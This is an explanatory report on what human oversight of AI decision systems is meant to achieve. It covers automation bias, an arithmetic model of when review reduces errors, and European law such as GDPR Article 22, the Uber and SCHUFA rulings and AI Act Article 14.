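# What human oversight of AI is expected to achieve and what it achieves in practice

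## What human oversight is and what it is expected to achieve

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a person to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce its risks. This overseer may be a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan, a caseworker who reviews a benefit decision computed by software, or a driver who watches the road while the car steers itself. Psychologists studied such work in process plants and cockpits decades ago. Since the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, lawmakers on several continents have required human involvement when algorithms are used in consequential decisions, and companies that develop AI systems often offer it as a safeguard.

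*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention by someone whom an organisation has assigned to the job and prepared for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harms less likely or less severe. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of the seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, distinguishes oversight from the training, interface design and staffing that make it possible.

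Scholars disagree about what counts as human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) restricts the term to human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. Gaube and colleagues also include developers who monitor a system's performance over weeks and retrain it. A practical argument for the narrower definition is that only an overseer who acts in real time can stop a wrong output before it affects anyone.

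### In the loop, on the loop, and advice that works like a decision

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs every refusal that a scoring program proposes. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in, as a safety driver does. Approving every output tends to produce a queue and pressure to clear it, while monitoring can mean long stretches when nothing happens.

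Writers use these terms differently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies "in the loop" to any individual involved in a single algorithmic decision, including people with no power to stop the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds two arrangements: a human out of the loop, where the system runs without human input, and a human in command, where people decide only what the system does at a high level. In her contribution to the Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described oversight in which a person examines an output only after someone contests it, a form that none of these labels fits well. She also noted that an overseer may look at every output or only at a sample.

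Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would stop using the "human in the loop" metaphor for decision systems. The metaphor fits remotely operated machines, where signals run from sensors to a controller and back to the motors, and a human can be part of that loop. A loan decision has no such return path, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything. The objection is fair, and those three questions are worth asking about any arrangement described this way.

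AI systems also differ in who makes the decision. Some produce advice for a person who decides, such as a risk score for a judge. Others decide by themselves unless a person steps in, as when a program stops a benefit payment. This distinction is clear on paper but often blurred in use, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has argued. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a tool that the police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS reasons that if a person accepts a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. It does not class every advisory tool as an automated decision-maker,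 but it proposes that organisations presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations.

### Six objectives

Lauber-Rönsberg lists five objectives that human oversight can serve: risk mitigation, trustworthiness of AI systems, human agency and autonomy, human-centred AI, and accountability. Crootof and colleagues approach the matter from the other side and ask what lawmakers might want the human to do. They find nine roles:

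- correcting errors, ill-fitting results and bias;
- keeping the system resilient when it fails;
- justifying decisions;
- protecting the dignity of the people affected;
- being accountable;
- standing in as proof that somebody has done something;
- adding friction, that is, slowing things down;
- keeping a job as a "warm body";
- serving as an interface between the system and its users.

To test oversight against evidence, this report condenses these lists into six objectives: legal compliance, prevention of harm, fairness, autonomy of the person affected, accountability, and warranted trust. Fairness is listed separately from prevention of harm because a reviewer can reduce total errors while widening the gap between groups. Preserving jobs is not included because a person can serve that purpose merely by being present.

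Legislators and regulators expect human oversight to secure legal compliance, but they frame that expectation differently. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on public-sector algorithms from around the world and found three approaches. The documents include 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare.

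Twenty documents, all legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The GDPR is the best known, and twelve of the twenty give people a right to have a human reconsider such a decision. Fourteen documents require that a human keep discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The remaining seven, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human input. None of them defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green identifies three recurring elements: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs other relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

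What counts as compliance therefore depends on the approach. If the law only bans solely automated decisions, a nominal reviewer may technically be enough. If it requires "meaningful" oversight, the reviewer needs authority, understanding and independence. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve as stand-ins, there to show that somebody has addressed the problem. An organisation can thus comply with the law without achieving any of the other five objectives.

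Most people who ask for human oversight probably want it to prevent harm. Legislators and vendors expect this too. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants, acknowledged that its algorithm can err and advised staff to override it where their professional judgment differed.

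Several of the nine roles contribute here. An overseer may correct plain errors, or adjust a result that is sound on average but wrong for a particular case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot provides resilience. A rule that a person must approve each trade would deliberately slow high-frequency trading.

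Oversight meets this objective if harms are fewer or less severe with the overseer than without. Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rough comparison. Its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, charged them and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. This suggests that reviewers removed many errors, but that a system with reviewers can still be wrong nearly half the time. The comparison was not an experiment, however, and the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest.

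Legislators, more than anyone else, expect human oversight to make decisions fairer. Crootof and colleagues think that concern about unequal treatment may explain why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado required human review of facial recognition, which misidentifies Black women more often than white men. To meet this expectation, review would have to narrow the gap between groups in error rates or in treatment. People disagree about which gap matters, so anyone who claims success has to specify which one narrowed. Fairness can also conflict with individual treatment, because the more exceptions a reviewer makes for particular circumstances, the less consistently the system treats similar cases. Consistency was often the reason for adopting an algorithm.

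Human oversight is expected to protect the autonomy of the person affected, which includes being treated as an individual, being able to reach a human, and being able to contest the decision. The public has voiced this expectation too; Green mentions protesters carrying signs that read "Families over Algorithms". Some lawyers in Europe describe having a human in the loop as a fundamental right. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, and a machine that decides something important about a person reduces them to their data. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view anachronistic. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human matters because they hear the person's circumstances, give reasons, and reconsider.

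Only the weaker version is practical to check. The check is whether people knew that a reviewer existed, whether they could reach one without undue expense or effort, and whether their objection could change the result. A right meets the objective poorly if few people know of it or if they can use it only after the harm has occurred.

Accountability means that somebody answers for the outcome. People who expect human oversight to provide it worry that officials and firms will otherwise avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm. Crootof and colleagues argue that holding the human accountable is fair only if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the overseer becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for something they could not control.

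A person can be held accountable for an accident that others were better placed to prevent. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations unnoticed. The Navy found him at fault and charged him with homicide. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced known consequences.

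Companies and public agencies invoke warranted trust more than any other objective when they present a system to the public. Wilson and colleagues describe assurances of human oversight as one of AI developers' most popular replies to concerns about bias and accountability, and coin "humanwashing" for cases where the human has no evident effect. An expert group of the European Commission expressed a similar hope in its ethics guidelines, which put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, already noted in *Ironies of Automation* that people will not accept high-risk systems without a human component.

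Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people judged a legal decision less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although the origin of the data influenced them far more. Adding a human could therefore raise confidence whether or not the human improves anything. The objective of warranted confidence is met only if confidence tracks performance, which requires measuring performance.

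### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions an overseer must meet to be able to mitigate risk. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which here means wanting to mitigate the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

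For example, an attendant might supervise a row of supermarket self-checkouts where a camera locks the till whenever it detects an item the customer seems not to have scanned.

- Causal power: the attendant can unlock the till and delete the alert. If a guard stops the customer at the door regardless, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the attendant can look at the bag and the receipt, and knows that the camera sometimes takes a customer's own phone for merchandise. A red light alone would not be enough.
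- Self-control: the attendant is alert and free to act. Somebody minding twelve tills at the end of a double shift may be unable to keep their attention on any of them.
- Fitting intentions: the attendant wants to get it right. A bonus for every theft recorded would give them a reason to believe the camera.

If any one of the four conditions is missing, the customer loses the protection. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This links preventing harm to accountability. For example, an attendant who cannot release the customer should not be blamed for a wrongful stop. The two objectives can also conflict. Having to justify decisions may make an overseer more careful, but if only overrides require a written report, some overseers will let a doubtful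 output stand to avoid the paperwork.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They describe the overseer's position rather than the results of oversight, and the EDPS has separate words for the two. Oversight is *meaningful* if the person takes an active part and has the standing to monitor the system in substance, rather than just completing a formality. It is *effective* if the person's involvement has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, by preventing harm, promoting fairness or making decisions more reliable. The EDPS blurs this distinction by also expecting meaningful involvement to improve the quality of decisions, and Sterz and colleagues treat the words as synonyms. The distinction is still useful because regulators can inspect whether a reviewer had time, training and authority, but need outcome data to tell whether that reviewer made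 decisions better. Even a conscientious reviewer with every resource may still make things worse, for reasons that psychologists have studied for decades.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without weighing evidence against it. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary evidence. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

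Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. When nothing bad happens for a while, they get into the habit of checking the system less, which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness".

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject an automated output even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. It can stem from too little trust in the system or too much confidence in oneself. Green reviews experiments in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones, so people cannot simply be divided into the trusting and the sceptical. The underlying difficulty is telling good outputs from bad ones. Urging reviewers to be more critical will not remove it, because reviewers who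 cannot tell the difference will just reject more of both.

Bainbridge's paper on industrial process control, which also draws examples from aviation, explains why the difficulty may be built into the job. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Both tasks are hard. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills needed to take over also decay without use.

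Her more serious irony is that the organisation installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it does the job well. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A computer that applies fully specified rules works faster and takes more dimensions into account than a person can, so nobody can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. If the organisation brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, that impression is a weak basis for overruling it.

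This argument is strongest where the overseer and the system have the same information, and weaker where the overseer knows something the system does not, as the physician in the transfusion example does. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators caught automated errors. But a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, fits Bainbridge's worry. Where the AI outperformed the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone, and where it did not, the combination brought gains.

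### When review reduces errors

Simple arithmetic shows how these tendencies combine in a yes/no decision, such as whether to flag a claim as fraudulent. Let *e* be the system's error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong), *d* the overseer's detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides), and *f* the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides). Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a correct output always produces an error.

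Out of all cases, then, the overseer fixes a share *d·e* and spoils a share *f·(1 − e)*. The errors that remain are

*e − d·e + f·(1 − e)*,

which is smaller than *e* only if

***d·e > f·(1 − e)***.

Automation bias lowers *d*, and algorithm aversion raises *f*. The condition can also be written as *d/f > (1 − e)/e*, which shows how the required ratio depends on the system's error rate. If the system errs in 10 percent of cases, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the overseer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 1 percent, the overseer has to be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

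The following table works this out for 1,000 cases and an overseer who catches 40 percent of the wrong outputs.

| Error rate *e* | False override rate *f* | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors made | Errors after review | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 | 5.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 | 2.4% |

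In the top row, the overseer catches 40 errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct outputs, so the organisation ends up with five more errors than it would have with no overseer. If the overseer catches the same share of errors but wrongly overrides only 2 percent of correct outputs, oversight clearly reduces errors. If the provider then improves the system until it errs in only 1 percent of cases, the same overseer more than doubles the number of errors. At that error rate, an overseer who still catches 40 percent of errors reduces the total only if they wrongly override less than about 0.4 percent of correct outputs.

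Michigan's system was at the other extreme, with 93 percent of its fraud findings wrong. An overseer who caught 40 percent of the wrong findings would have reduced total errors even while rejecting every correct one. Review is most likely to help where the system is so poor that nobody should have deployed it, and the EDPS warns against using human oversight to justify deploying defective systems.

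The condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A missed haemorrhage, for example, is usually worse than an unnecessary second look. Each side of the inequality therefore needs to be weighted by the seriousness of its errors. In the bottom row of the table, review would be worthwhile if each error the overseer fixed were at least five times as serious as each error the overseer made. Decisions with more than two options are harder for the overseer, who can rightly reject an output and then choose another wrong one. The inequality also measures only error reduction. Crootof and colleagues stress that a lawmaker may want a human present for the sake of dignity or accountability, even if decisions become somewhat less accurate. That choice is legitimate, but a lawmaker who makes it should not also promise fewer errors.

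Organisations often know neither *d* nor *f*. They can easily measure the override rate, the share of all outputs that overseers override, but this rate alone does not show whether overseers are judging independently or rubber-stamping. In the middle row of the table, the overseer overrides 58 outputs in 1,000 and reduces the errors from 100 to 78. An overseer with the same override rate of 5.8 percent who picked outputs at random would on average override about six wrong ones and 52 correct ones, raising the errors to about 146. Even if the system's error rate is known to be 10 percent, 58 overrides could leave anywhere from 42 errors, if every override was right, to 158, if every one was wrong. An override rate near zero may mean that the reviewer is inattentive or that the system makes hardly any errors.

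Telling these cases apart requires knowing the right answer for a sample of decisions, including those where the overseer accepted the output. Later tests may reveal the right answer for a medical scan, but it may never be known for a rejected job applicant, who doesn't get the chance to do the work.

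## European law: when a human's involvement counts

European law regulates human involvement in two ways. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions in which no human takes a meaningful part, so whether it applies depends on what a person did in a particular case. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, set requirements in advance. Companies must build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and the organisations that use those systems must appoint suitable overseers. Courts have already applied Article 22 to cases involving human reviewers, while the AI Act's oversight duties will not apply before December 2027.

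### A human before the decision or a human after it

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly, as a loan refusal does. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) sets out the three exceptions: software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

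Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part before the decision takes effect. If software decides alone under an exception, a human reviews the decision afterwards, often only on request. Review on request protects only people who know they can ask for it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

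The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough, but European data protection authorities have issued guidelines on it, last revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, summarises them. The involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They should also consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but not self-control or fitting intentions, so a tired reviewer, or one who gets a bonus for agreeing with the system, could meet them.

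### Uber's risk team and Ola's scores

Four Uber drivers put this test before the Amsterdam courts after Uber accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond those the software supplied. Both employees had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* case summary. The arrangement was fairly demanding on paper, and the district court accepted in March 2021 that the decisions were not solely automated.

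The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023 for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers or let them give their side. Uber said its team in Krakow investigated cases manually, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the appeal reports that nothing showed these investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

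The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made actual human intervention plausible enough for the court. An interview is sensible evidence that somebody was deciding, because it gives the driver a chance to correct a mistake, but it doesn't show that Uber decided correctly. The court was testing whether a human took part, and neither side had to establish how often the risk team caught the software's errors.

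Two related appeals, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola, concerned systems that ran continuously. Drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions with significant effects and granted most of the requests for information. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Both companies invoked trade secrets, but the court ruled that these could not justify withholding everything.

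Uber was slow to comply with the deactivation ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

The Court of Appeal also held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only decisions that are *solely* automated. The right does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part, even if the decision rests mostly on an algorithm's output. Metikoš criticises this reading and points out that the Austrian authority took the broader view in 2020. His criticism seems correct to the extent that the right exists to help people challenge decisions. A driver needs to understand a fraud score about as much when a human reviewer relied heavily on it as when no human reviewed the decision.

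### When a score is already the decision

Two companies can also split a decision, with one computing a score and the other acting on it. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in SCHUFA (case C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not tell the applicant how it had weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

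The human here was the person at the bank who handled the application and could lend despite the score. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score nevertheless led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants might get no explanation, because SCHUFA could refuse by saying it had made no decision, and the bank did not know how the score worked. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the practice.

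Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that the test is what actually determines the outcome, and that a human's formal or even substantive powers do not settle this. They conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The ruling affected governments as well as lenders. In April 2024 the Dutch state secretary for taxation sought advice on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications, and the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

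The Court's approach closes a loophole, but "strongly" is hard to apply. A bank that follows 99 scores out of 100 may have careless staff or good scores, and its override rate cannot show which. That may not matter under the SCHUFA test, which concerns who effectively decides, not whether the decision is right. But the test gives a cautious bank a reason to override more scores for appearances' sake. If staff have no better information than the score, the extra overrides will mostly add errors.

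Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Nobody claimed that a person had considered the customer's case, so the dispute was about what explanation Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer. An Austrian court had already found the company's information inadequate, and the customer was trying to enforce that finding.

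The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A formula or a detailed description of every computational step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. For oversight, the explanation matters mainly at the second point of entry, because people who don't know why they were turned down have little to say to a reviewer. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch authority sees the explanation as a means of using the other rights, including the right to human intervention.

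| Case | What the human did | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber deactivations, Amsterdam, 2023 | Two employees reviewed fraud alerts; one driver had an interview | Did a human demonstrably influence the decision? | Solely automated for three drivers, not for the fourth |
| Uber and Ola information requests, Amsterdam, 2023 | No meaningful part in several processes, such as matching | Is the decision solely automated, with significant effects? | Companies had to disclose factors and weights |
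| SCHUFA, 2023 | Bank staff could depart from the score but rarely did | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? | If so, the score is itself the automated decision |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, 2025 | No human review in dispute | Can the person understand how their data produced the result? | A formula alone is not an adequate explanation |

### What regulators ask organisations to show

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has done the most to turn these rulings into instructions. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on the European guidelines, court decisions, scientific literature and staff experience, and covers human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority discussed the draft with its counterparts in other countries and published the final version in July 2025. According to PPC Land, the central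 demand is that assessors have real authority to overrule the algorithm and use that authority when a case warrants it. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) adds that assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

This means an organisation would need to show what its reviewers could see, how much freedom they had, and how the process let them use it, not just that someone clicked "approve". The Uber ruling suggests keeping records of individual cases too, such as notes of what a reviewer checked and what the person affected said. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports an objection that is hard to answer. Respondents to the consultation thought meaningful intervention impossible where an algorithm relies on data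 and processes that people cannot understand. Some wanted the guidance to mention techniques for explaining outputs. Those may help, but a persuasive explanation can also lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output.

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, software acting without human intervention closed some accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud and others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not informed drivers adequately.

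Uber is appealing. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed any permanent closure, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. If the fine is upheld, it will show that leaving humans out can be very expensive. Organisations will learn little from it about how good a review must be, because the authority found that no review took place.

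The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful. Organisations may generally make solely automated decisions without one of the three EU grounds, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people, let them make representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. UK law therefore shifts most of the protection from restricting automated decisions to letting people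 challenge them afterwards, which depends on people asking.

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under that text, as PPC Land explains, a company could decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would make the contract exception easier to use, because automation would no longer risk being considered unnecessary just because a human could decide instead. The change was still a proposal in August 2026 and is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect that July.

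### Article 14, duty by duty

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates machinery or toys, by imposing duties on whoever puts the product on the market. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, employment, credit and policing. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that these make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market.

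Responsibility for oversight is shared between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Providers may build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

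For example, if a university uses software to detect cheating in online exams, the software's provider must enable the invigilator to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

- **Understanding and monitoring, point (a).** The invigilator must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions. The provider might explain that the software flags students for looking away from the screen and does so too often for students with certain disabilities.
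- **Awareness of automation bias, point (b).** The invigilator must be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such flags.
- **Interpretation, point (c).** A suspicion score of 80 may not mean an 80 percent chance of cheating, and the provider has to supply the means to read it correctly.
- **Override, point (d).** The invigilator must be able to ignore or reverse a flag, or decide not to use the software for a particular exam.
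- **Intervention, point (e).** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the software to a halt in a safe state. Here that would presumably mean one in which students can finish the exam.

Article 26 requires the university to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Point (d) especially depends on this. The provider can put an override button on the screen, but only the university can ensure that an invigilator isn't reprimanded for pressing it. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg notes that overseers can be employees or outside contractors, and that the Act does not require private end users to oversee anything. She leaves open what happens when a product, such as a smart toy, has no deployer.

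The provision on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is much more specific. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can easily lead to detention.

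Requiring a second person to verify a match stops more wrong matches but also rejects more correct ones. Suppose each verifier rejects 40 percent of wrong matches and 5 percent of correct ones, and they err independently. A wrong match gets through only if both accept it, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of cases, so together they stop 64 percent. They also reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of correct matches. This is worthwhile if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed identification. If both people tend to trust the computer for the same reasons, they will make the same mistakes and the benefit will shrink.

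### A promise of review can avoid the duties

Whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on human review. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, and providers make that assessment themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier single out one ground for exemption, which covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review". The Act sets no standard for this review. If the reviewer simply adopts the software's suggestion, the provider may have avoided the oversight duties by relying on ineffective review. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that providers should have to check for automation bias before claiming the exemption.

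The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so it does not apply to much of hiring and credit scoring. Still, as with Article 22, an organisation can reduce the protections that apply by asserting that a human is involved, and it has an interest in being believed.

### What applied in late 2026

According to the Commission's marked-up text, the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed when it applies. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody has had to comply with Article 14 yet, so no fines or court rulings show how strictly authorities will read it.

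Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has commissioned and recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards under the Act in May 2023, and they were still drafting them when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in July 2025. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has meanwhile issued guidance on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*. Companies appear to find the requirement unclear. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, an opinion piece from November, complains that nobody says exactly how to comply with it or how authorities will enforce it.

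### The trouble with legislating against automation bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The Commission's first draft of April 2021 already mentioned it. The European Parliament cited experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final Act does not explain why it names only this bias.

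Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that point (b) places the duty only on the provider. Automation bias depends partly on the interface and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, fatigue, training, task complexity and whether people must answer for their decisions, which the deployer largely controls. A provider could add a sentence about automation bias to the manual and claim to have complied, while the deployer gives each reviewer 400 cases a day. Laux and Ruschemeier would prevent this by reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also raise awareness of automation bias wherever they control its causes. The words "training" and "support" allow that reading, but no court has adopted it.

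Another difficulty is that awareness is a state of mind, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, measures must work, and automation bias could be evidence that they did not. But someone would have to prove that the bias occurred. One wrong decision proves very little, since a careful reviewer also makes mistakes. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating a workplace's decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much for a lawsuit. There is no standard test for automation bias, and experience with the Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious associations, is not encouraging because psychologists still dispute its predictive value.

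They conclude that courts will probably depend on experts who examine the conditions of review. An expert might read the instructions that reviewers received or check the time stamps in the system's logs. The time stamps can show that a reviewer did not read a file, for example if they approved 40 pages in three seconds. They are weaker evidence that a review succeeded, because a reviewer who took ten minutes may have read the file carefully and still deferred to the machine.

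It may also be unclear what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that considers its hiring software fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 30 percent and the men's is 40 percent, a ratio of 75 percent, so the software fails the provider's test. One more woman would have made the ratio 100 percent. An overseer could reasonably decide that a difference of one applicant in so small a group proves nothing, and EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on fixed ratios, would not bind them to the provider's threshold. If they let the result stand, it would be very hard to tell whether they deferred to the software or exercised judgment.

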